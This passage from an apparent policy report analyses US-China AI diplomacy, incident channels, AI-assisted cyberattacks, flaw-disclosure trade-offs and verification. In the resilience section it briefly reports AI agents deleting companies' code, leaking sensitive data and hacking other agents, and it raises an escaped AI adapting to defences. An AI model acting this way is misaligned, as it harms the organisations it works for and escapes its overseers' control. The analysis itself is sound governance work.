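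Donald Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments published the outcome. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

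The texts also use different names for the technology. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Most other writers use it only for hypothetical systems, so a reader could easily think that the American text covers only machines that do not exist yet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text does not use it. The difference may not matter while diplomats are drafting statements, but it could matter when an official has to decide whether the channel covers a failure at a laboratory.

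ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry also said China and the US would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could be as important as the AI channel, because the military would be the first to encounter an AI failure in a warship or radar system.

Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, keep the technology subject to human judgement, and set up a direct channel to alert each other promptly to serious incidents involving their own models. These are only the US government's expectations, and EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

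The third understanding came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's published account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions. Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

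The military part of the understanding comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. He described the agreement in several ways, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the attack would satisfy the last version but break the first.

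"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a hundred targets is involved but cannot have checked them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The 2024 nuclear understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ordinary military decisions are far more numerous, and armed forces can make them faster by automating them.

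### Is the incident channel working?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report that the dialogue's November session took place or that either government has used the channel. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), a Caixin opinion piece of 24 November, Gilad Abiri called the agreement a good first step and still described the next session as due that month. The two governments may have met without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials a reason to have something ready.

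A working channel needs people to answer it, a shared idea of when to use it, and some agreement on what happens next. EconoTimes found none of these in public statements. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks the two countries could start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though distrust might hinder this.

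A line of communication is also useless if one side refuses to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. China declined, even though the line already existed.

The United States and the Soviet Union had worse relations and still agreed in writing on when to warn each other. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1971 agreement, they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. They also promised to warn each other if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects.

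The 1971 agreement would be a good starting point for an AI agreement. It covered incidents that the owner could not yet explain, so neither side had to admit fault or finish an investigation before warning the other. An AI equivalent might cover any system that is attacking computers in the other country without orders from its own government. The warning would be believable only if the sender also tried to stop the system, which is why the 1971 agreement combined the duty to warn with a duty to act.

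Another limit, according to Abiri, is that a channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Abiri therefore wants the governments to talk next about what developers must do before they release a powerful system, but sees American policy as an obstacle. Bessent's expected agenda includes tests before release, but exchanging advice on testing would not oblige developers to do it.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

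Real attacks have already tested these arrangements. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

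On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

The timing fits AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking. Closed models' hacking abilities jumped in April 2026, so attackers would have gained similar abilities from open models between August and November. This evidence is only circumstantial, since cheaper tools and illicit access to closed models could also explain a rise in attacks.

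National agencies detected the problem and warned the public, so that part of the system worked, but the warnings were not especially quick. The NCSC's came up to 12 weeks after the rise began, and the FBI's came at least 5 weeks after the start of the campaigns it described. Agencies may well have privately warned the operators of power stations and hospitals earlier.

The incident channel between the United States and China would not have helped much, even if it had been fully staffed. As Bessent describes it, each country would report serious incidents involving its own models. But developers cannot monitor open-weight models, so the Chinese government might know nothing about an attack that used a Chinese model, and the victims would know first. To be useful against this kind of attack, a channel would have to let the victim's government ask for help and oblige the other government to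 reply.

A warning from Washington could also sound like an accusation. In the interview about the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to be ahead. A Chinese official who then offered technical help might appear to be accepting the blame. If the two governments discussed the attackers and their methods, and not which country the model came from, each could help without conceding anything.

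A threshold for single incidents would miss much of this harm too. A thousand break-ins at small companies can cost more than one at a power station, though no single one would justify a call between governments. Health officials handle a similar problem by watching for clusters of cases. Cybersecurity agencies could pool regular counts of AI-assisted attacks and raise an alarm when the total jumps.

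### Resilience

Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the NCSC saw, so the most effective measures against them required no agreement with a rival. Resilience, the ability to keep working through a failure or attack and recover quickly, is an attractive goal for countries that distrust each other, because a hospital with good backups is safer no matter who attacks it or what China or the United States has promised.

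Jackson argues that countries need resilience even if nobody intends harm. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote that some accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly connected that people have no time to correct an error. AI agents, which act fast and sometimes unpredictably, are now being added to such systems. Jackson lists cases in which agents have deleted companies' code, leaked sensitive information and hacked other agents. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

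Failures can spread widely through tightly connected systems even without AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries. Staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Organisations that could go back to using paper, or that had tried the update on a few computers first, would have suffered less.

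Jackson also makes a case for resilience that should appeal to governments with no interest in cooperation. He describes the AI race as a sprint followed by a marathon. The sprint ends when somebody builds a sufficiently advanced AI. The marathon is the long period of using it, and the winner is whoever keeps the most benefit after losses from accidents and misuse. Suppose advanced AI is worth 10 units a year (these figures are illustrative, not Jackson's). A leader that loses 4 units a year to incidents keeps 60 over ten years. A rival that starts two years later but loses only 2 a year keeps 64 over the same period.

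This argument holds only if the leader's losses are fairly large and the first-mover advantage is not decisive. If the first state to develop advanced AI could dominate the others, a resilient latecomer would never get to compete over the long term. Jackson applies the argument to futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, where incidents are frequent and costly but a country can survive them.

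Resilience helps least in the worst cases. A hospital can restore its records from backups, but a vaccine developed during an epidemic comes too late for the people who have already died. A capable AI system that had escaped its operator's control might also adapt to each defence, unlike a storm or a faulty update.

Resilience can even make a race more tempting. In the RAND model's illustrative coordination game, the temptation to accelerate was 1.2, less than the shared loss, c, of 2, so mutual caution was stable. If better preparation halved c to 1, each country would again gain by accelerating. But resilience also has the opposite effect, because a country that can withstand its rival's breakthrough loses less by coming second. If this raised the value of second place, B, from 4 to 6, the temptation would fall to 0.8 and caution would be stable again. On this reasoning, governments should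 put special effort into defences that protect them from a rival's lead, such as secure communications and armed forces that can survive a first strike.

In practice, resilience also requires some cooperation. Many countries run the same software, so if one finds a flaw and keeps it secret, the others remain exposed. A failure at a badly protected supplier can also spread to well-protected customers. Poorer countries may be unable to afford modern security or disease surveillance, and rich ones have a selfish reason to help them, because the first sign of an engineered disease could appear in a clinic anywhere. Vaccines, software fixes and training for emergency teams are easier to share with a distrusted state than chips or model weights, since they do much less to help it build a dangerous model.

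## Where do the goals conflict?

Many measures for coordinating on AI serve one goal but hinder another. A warning about a software flaw, for example, helps governments protect their systems, but any government that receives it might leak it to attackers. Negotiators can seldom remove such a conflict, but they can often reduce it by having states share, or open to inspection, only part of what is in dispute.

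### Sharing knowledge and preventing its spread

States need to share knowledge about dangerous abilities to understand the risks, but the same knowledge can help someone acquire those abilities. For example, the methods for testing whether a model can design a new pathogen would be just as useful to a terrorist.

Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. When the trade-off is less favorable, the United States and China could discuss general approaches to testing without discussing the techniques themselves. This rule of thumb helps in clear cases, but it can't settle close ones because nobody has a suitable unit for measuring safety.

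Microsoft has run into this conflict with its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies around the world early details of flaws in its products so that they can protect their customers. In 2025 it warned members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and it saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July. The timing led some experts to suspect a member of misusing the warnings, Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Beijing denied any part in the attacks, and Microsoft would not discuss its investigation. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, Chinese operatives used the flaws to hack at least half a dozen US government agencies.

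Microsoft responded by no longer giving some members "proof-of-concept" code, which demonstrates a working attack. They now receive only general written descriptions (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025). The restriction applies to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to their governments (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). China is one such country, but a criterion based on a law is easier to defend than one based on nationality, because a country can change its law. The restriction also weakens protection for these companies' customers, who may be innocent.

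AI safety institutes also have to weigh sharing information against protecting it. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) asks whether information the British and American institutes might share with the rest of their international network contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak would help somebody build more capable systems or harm national security. Testing standards, software for running tests and definitions of an AI incident raise neither concern, so the institutes should share them by default. Test results for unreleased models are riskier, and the institutes should share them only with trusted allies, if at all. The institutes should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and forecasts of future abilities.

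Under these tests, the institutes would probably not tell the whole network about a serious software flaw, since a leak would be dangerous. But the tests leave out how soon attackers would find the flaw anyway, and what would then happen to the states that had not been warned.

### How many states should an institute warn?

The numbers in this example are invented. An institute finds that a model can exploit a flaw in widely used software. It can tell 5 states or 30, and each state it tells has an independent 2% chance of leaking the flaw to attackers. Telling 5 states leaves 80% of systems unprotected, and telling 30 leaves 20%. The harm if attackers learn of the flaw is proportional to the share of systems left unprotected, and would be 100 if no systems were protected.

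The chance that none of n states leaks is 0.98ⁿ. For 5 states this is 0.904, so there is a 9.6% chance of a leak. For 30 states it is 0.545, and the chance of a leak is 45.5%. If attackers cannot find the flaw themselves, the expected harm is

- with 5 states: 0.096 × 80 = 7.7
- with 30 states: 0.455 × 20 = 9.1

The small circle is slightly better. Now let q be the probability that attackers find the flaw without a leak. They remain ignorant only if they fail to find it and every state keeps the secret, so the expected harm is

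100 × unprotected share × [1 − (1 − q) × 0.98ⁿ].

When q is one half, this gives 80 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.904) = 43.8 for 5 states and 20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.545) = 14.5 for 30. The two circles do equally well when

80 − 72.3(1 − q) = 20 − 10.9(1 − q),

which makes 1 − q equal to 60/61.4 and q about 2.3%. Above that, the wide circle wins. The threshold is so low because the small circle starts with an advantage of only 1.4, and each percentage point added to q costs it 0.72, compared with 0.11 for the wide circle.

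The table adds a third option, telling nobody, which leaves every system unprotected but rules out a leak by another state.

| Chance that attackers find the flaw | Tell nobody | Tell 5 states | Tell 30 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| 2.3% | 2.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 43.8 | 14.5 |

Silence is the best of the three options until q reaches about 10%, and the wide circle is best above that. With these numbers, the small circle is never the best choice, because it risks a leak and protects few systems. A different small circle, such as the countries whose companies maintain the software, could do much better.

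The model treats all states as equally likely to leak the flaw, but some are more likely to than others, as Microsoft's new rule assumes. It leaves out states that might use the flaw for their own spying, and it has no software maker who could repair the flaw for everybody. It treats all systems as equally important, although a hospital matters more than an online shop. It also assumes that states protect their systems the moment they hear of the flaw and that q stays fixed, whereas in reality repairs take time and attackers get better.

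### What decides how widely to share?

Time matters most, because it determines how likely attackers are to find the flaw. If the institute used a closed model well ahead of anything attackers have, q may be low at first and then rise as open-weight models catch up. AISI estimates that catching up in hacking takes four to seven months. If the institute used a model that anyone can buy, q may be high from the first day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is already measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

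A real case from autumn 2026 involved PHP, a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. According to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026), the security company Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August, using its own tool and commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Within two days, its researchers confirmed that an attacker could take over sites built with Drupal or WordPress without logging in. They told PHP's security team on 24 August. The team acknowledged the reports four weeks later and released fixes on 21 October.

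Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that details of two flaws leaked a day before the planned announcement. Attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and mass activity began shortly after the repairs came out. Whether the first attackers had found a flaw themselves or heard about it, secrecy had allowed about eight weeks for repairs, and half of that time passed before the security team acknowledged the reports.

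The PHP Foundation explained that a small group of volunteers and staff worked by consensus and feared choosing the wrong repair (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). One of the flaws dated back to an audit in 2024. On the day of the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. This defence is crude, but it works at once and doesn't require anyone to understand the flaw.

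Second, the case for a wide circle is weaker if defenders are slow to use what they learn. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a study by the credit rating agency Moody's (described in Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If telling 30 states still left half of all systems unprotected, q would have to exceed about 33%, up from 2.3%, for the wide circle to be better than the small one.

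An institute may also be able to disclose only part of what it knows. Suppose it gives 5 states the full details and tells the other 25 only to switch off a certain feature, and that this leaves 40% of systems unprotected. If attackers can learn nothing useful from the instruction, only the first 5 states can leak, and with q at zero the expected harm is 0.096 × 40, or 3.8. This is lower than with either circle, and it stays lower until q reaches about 21%. If the instruction is enough of a clue for attackers, all 30 states can leak it, and the expected harm rises to 0.455 × 40, or 18.2, which is higher than with either circle.

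AI is making such clues more dangerous. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, published a proposed fix for a flaw in a web library written in OCaml. Within ten minutes his server was receiving probes for that exact type of flaw, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. He then gave an AI model only a vague description of the flaw, and it wrote a working attack in under a minute. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concludes that a rumour can now be enough. Software projects have traditionally kept flaws quiet until the fix was ready, and Willison doubts this practice can survive when attacks can follow so quickly.

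Partial disclosure is still possible, but it must reveal as little as it can about the flaw, and the repair must follow quickly. A company can hide an urgent repair among many routine ones in an automatic update. An institute could scan a partner's systems and report only which machines need attention. Both methods require the partner to trust someone else's software, which a rival may refuse to do.

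### Which safety research could rivals share?

Research raises the same problem as warnings, but over years. Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks that a state should weigh before working with a rival on technical AI safety. The work could

- advance the most capable AI anywhere, because methods that make models safer often make them more useful too
- help the rival in particular to catch up or get ahead
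- reveal secrets about other strategic matters, such as the weak points of a power grid
- give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by planting a back door in shared software

They then assess four areas of research for these risks. They judge cooperation on verification mechanisms and protocols to be less challenging than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, but add that states need not avoid the latter two.

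| Area | Example | Main danger | Safer part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Exposing details of chips and security, or a back door that lets one side fake compliance | Claims whose content both sides already know |
| Protocols | Agreed safety frameworks and definitions of incidents | States promoting standards that favour their own companies | Topics both sides already understand |
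| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival using it to build dangerous systems | General software for running tests |
| Evaluations | Methods for measuring dangerous abilities | Techniques that draw out a model's best performance and so help to improve it | Research on whether tests are reliable, and tests for bias or false content |

Verification tends not to reveal secrets or advance AI capabilities, because it confirms a claim and need not discover anything new. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model would reveal a secret. If both sides already have a particular data set, though, checking the developer's claim to have used it reveals only whether the claim is true. A method for proving how much compute a training run used is also unlikely to make anyone's models better. Some mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves correctly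 are exceptions, since they can uncover properties its developers had not noticed.

Protocols suit international coordination because they contain existing knowledge. Two states can agree on what counts as an AI incident without showing each other a model. The danger is mostly political. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors have used favourable international standards to pressure foreign companies in China, but they consider this an exception and find that the main standards bodies still work.

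Evaluations are harder to share because a good test needs techniques for getting the most out of a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their models. For instance, telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its performance on many tasks. The instruction helped testers, and developers later built it into products. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure progress. Sharing infrastructure is risky because computers can be used for almost anything, though a shared cluster would let each side see some of what the other was doing.

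The ranking is persuasive on risk, but by design the paper does not assess how much good each kind of research would do. Evaluations may be worth more risk if they are what governments most need. The international network of institutes already concentrates on them, which makes sense because its members are mostly allies. Protocols seem a better starting point for the United States and China, partly because their new incident channel has no public definition of an incident.

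There are encouraging precedents for cooperation between rivals. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them agree on how to verify limits on testing. AI safeguards built into a model's training may be harder to share on their own than these locks were.

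### Inspection and secrecy

Countries can develop verification methods together more easily than they can submit to verification themselves. An inspector who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to copy a design or plan an attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Bucknall and colleagues cite, argue that arms control is rare for this reason. In a data centre, someone counting chips might learn which security systems protect them, and a record of the computations run there could expose a company's training methods.

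The most promising remedy is to limit what the inspector's instruments can detect. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly unarmed observation planes over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The observed country could inspect the plane beforehand or provide its own plane instead. These rules largely solved the problem of secrecy, but relations between the parties were bad, and the United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia a year later.

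British and Norwegian researchers developed an "information barrier" for nuclear warheads, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only a green or red light. An AI version might report only whether a data centre's total training compute was below a limit. Each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the device. Bucknall and colleagues suggest designing such tools in the open and paying generous rewards to anyone who finds a fault.

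Secrecy also creates conflict between institutes and the companies in their own countries. Thurnherr warns that a company may stop volunteering information to its institute if the institute shares the company's secrets too widely. The institute might then have less to share with its partners. It can reduce this risk by waiting until a model is on the market before passing on the results of earlier tests, but this delays any warning to its partners. A legal duty to disclose, combined with strict confidentiality, would make the institute less dependent on companies' goodwill.

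### Restricting access and winning partners

A country that gets no benefit from a restriction has little reason to help enforce it. The June 2026 controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 left America's allies in this position, and some began to talk about finding other suppliers. Even Anthropic's own limits on who could use Mythos created pressure. After Project Glasswing started, governments, intelligence agencies and banks began courting the company for access, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*.

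Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, considers it sensible to start with the largest software makers, because the model works best on their widely used programs and they can fix those programs for everyone. This leaves out medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks' software. The model is probably worse at finding flaws in these, but an attacker with specialist knowledge could make up for that.

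States can ease this conflict by sharing what a model produces while keeping control of the model itself. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post on US policy, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, though it calls the line between them fuzzy. It suggests that benefits such as money and monitored access to a private model could draw states into a coalition for safe development. A country could also receive a model-generated list of urgent repairs for its power grid without being able to use the model. The list would protect the country but do less for a government that wants its own companies to build products with AI.

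Analysts disagree about whether such benefits belong in talks with China. Sheehan wants the United States to walk away if Chinese officials offer more safety in exchange for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise proposes exchanging information regularly without negotiating, and holding any talks on export controls separately. This is good advice for exchanging test methods, which serves each country's own interest. But it won't get either country to accept a limit that makes it lose money or power, so the two will eventually have to bargain over such limits, even if they do so in separate talks.

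### Restraint and defence

A state that doesn't build models that are good at finding software flaws may miss weaknesses in its own systems, but building them, even for defence, will look threatening to its rivals. In June 2026 a US official confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of them within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. The news gave American officials good reason to start repairs, but it would also have given Chinese officials good reason to wonder how their own systems would fare against the model.

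Restraint can also burden defenders more than attackers, because defenders are more likely to obey the rules. Madhavapeddy first asked Anthropic's Fable to investigate the flaw in his own project, but its security safeguards led it to refuse. The attack came from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cybersecurity experts who protested against the June controls told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so the order deprived defenders of a useful tool while attackers could use others. Their argument would be weaker for a model that was far ahead of the alternatives.

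Restricting how people use a model hinders defenders less than banning possession of it. For example, developers could let verified maintainers use the model to examine software they are responsible for, and keep records of that use.

Governments could also make their defensive purpose more credible by promptly reporting the flaws their models find in civilian software. The United States already has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Once a software maker has repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, nobody can exploit it, so rivals can see that the reporting government has given up one way to attack. A suspicious government would still assume, perhaps correctly, that the other side was keeping its best discoveries.

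### Wide membership and demanding rules

An agreement usually requires less of governments when more of them have to accept it. The Seoul statement could attract 27 countries and the EU because it committed them to no joint work, whereas joint testing by the British and American institutes needed only two allies to agree.

How many participants an agreement needs depends on its purpose. The United States and China have so much of the world's AI computing power that a strict limit on training could achieve a lot with only those two countries, while an agreement among all the others would achieve little. Rules on releasing open-weight models need to cover every developer near the frontier, because a single release makes the others' caution pointless. Warnings about engineered diseases or software flaws are most useful if they reach almost everyone.

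Letting countries join on different terms can ease the conflict. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, began with 24 countries and the European Economic Community. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the parties have tightened the rules several times. An AI agreement could start with strict duties for the few states that have frontier developers and ask others only to report incidents and prevent chip smuggling. The comparison is limited because industry found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, while a state that gives up frontier AI has nothing equivalent to switch to.

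### Where the goals help each other

Some measures serve several goals at once. Exchanging information about safety practices improves each side's methods and can also weaken the incentive to race. Sheehan points out that leaders who know nothing about a rival's tests and safeguards will assume it has none. Although he does not expect Chinese and American officials to trust each other's promises, an official who asks detailed questions can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which helps in predicting what it will do. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that cooperation in a future emergency might depend on relationships experts build now.

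Common testing standards also make reliable development cheaper. Thurnherr notes that companies can then spend more on safety because they don't have to satisfy conflicting demands from different countries, and that they have less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest.

Better protection for model weights keeps them from criminals. It also makes it less risky for a state to slow down, because a rival is less able to catch up by stealing them. Bucknall and colleagues think countries could develop common security standards without revealing their own defences, as they have long done with encryption.

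Faster repairs may help most, because they reduce the damage from an attack and make it safer to share information. In the disclosure example, suppose states acted on a warning so quickly that telling 30 of them left only 5% of systems unprotected. Even if attackers could learn of the flaw only through a leak, the expected harm would be 0.455 × 5, or 2.3, compared with 7.7 if only the small circle were told.

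## Which goals do governments and researchers put first?

Governments' priorities depend largely on whether their countries have frontier AI developers. Those that do have a lead to protect or a gap to close, while others may care more about whether they can use AI at all. Researchers disagree mostly about the order in which rivals should take on commitments.

### The United States

President Trump set out the American position in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), he called AI "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House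 pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". Opposing only globalist regulation would leave room for strict American rules or a deal with China.

The US administration's first aim is for American companies to stay ahead in AI and sell their products widely. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 requires federal agencies to promote American AI abroad and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, White House science adviser Katie Strickland emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

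Of the three goals, the United States is most willing to work with China on limiting harms, especially harms from people whom neither government controls. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that Treasury officials named "security and threats from nonstate actors" as a subject for cooperation before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause in development "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Twelve days later he proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. These positions are consistent, since a warning system does not slow American companies down.

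On managed proliferation, the United States mostly acts against China. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

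The main American project with partners is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on supply chains. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit in June 2026. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department then invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The money would pay for a system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

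Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise asked what Pax Silica had to offer without a public framework or roadmap, and thought its funding was small for its ambitions. After the suspension of Fable 5 in June, many signatories also wanted Pax Silica to reassure them that they would keep their access to American frontier models, which a coalition that secures the supply of chips does not do.

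Bessent's reason for refusing to pause could also be self-fulfilling. In the two-country model, a government that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, so Beijing can point to Washington in the same way. The administration could fairly reply that nobody has shown how it would know whether China had paused. A lead can also help with safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of IFP's proposals, includes extending the American lead over China to gain leverage and time for managing risks. But extra time reduces risk only if somebody uses it to take precautions, and the executive order of June 2026 leaves that choice to the companies.

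### China

China stresses safety in talks with the United States. Xi Jinping urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen, Xi again asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of that meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

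China talks at least as much about access when it deals with other countries. EconoTimes' *China’s APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026) reports that the statement China proposed to APEC paired safe and trusted AI with wider use in health care, education and energy. Two days before Trump's speech, the Chinese diplomat Chen Xu, who chaired APEC's senior officials, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The consensus was probably not very demanding, since the United States could share it so soon before rejecting global rules. Xi also promised $20 million for APEC cooperation and new institutions, though the money covers clean energy and small businesses as well as digital technology.

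China's largest institutional project is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, with headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai. Chinese officials present China as a partner that helps countries build their own capability and narrow the "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club. They have had modest success so far. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, but none is Western and few are African. Participants in the discussion noted that few of the signatories were high-level and saw the launch as more about optics than clear commitments. The shortage of African members is the more serious weakness, because many of the countries that most need help with computing power and skills are in Africa.

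A defender of China's approach could argue that it has already produced results. Participants suggested that Chinese companies have built more capacity abroad by releasing open-weight models than Chinese diplomats have through promises, and a country can download these models without joining any organization or agreement. But some of the models have hardly any safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's calls for safety.

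Judging by its actions, China's first priority is spreading the use of AI, at home and then abroad. It has given up little by calling for safety while the United States refuses global rules. Those calls have some substance, since Chinese law already uses the risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, but a better test of China's commitment would be whether it accepts limits on its own companies' releases.

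### The European Union and the middle powers

The EU puts reliable development first and has done the most to make it a legal duty. Speaking for the EU in Geneva, European Commission official Roberto Viola called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. That summer, the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, by 16 months.

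The EU's delay concerns particular uses of AI, and the separate duties on developers of the most capable models still apply. For advanced AI, then, it is only partly fair to say that the EU has joined the race it warned against. Its larger difficulty is that most of the models it regulates are American or Chinese, so its rules depend on foreign companies continuing to want European customers.

Other middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, want AI systems that are safe and a supply that nobody can suddenly cut off. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* offers a way to think about their choices, sorting possible futures by where most of the economic value of AI arises and how open advanced models are. Europe will need the US government's goodwill if the best models stay closed and American, but it can bargain harder if open models keep up.

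Nobody knows which future will happen, so these countries have good reason to keep several suppliers and join more than one forum, though they may end up with little influence in any forum. Their best protection against this is that some of them make things both great powers need. The Netherlands, for example, has no frontier laboratory but gained influence over chip policy because of the machines made by ASML, a Dutch company.

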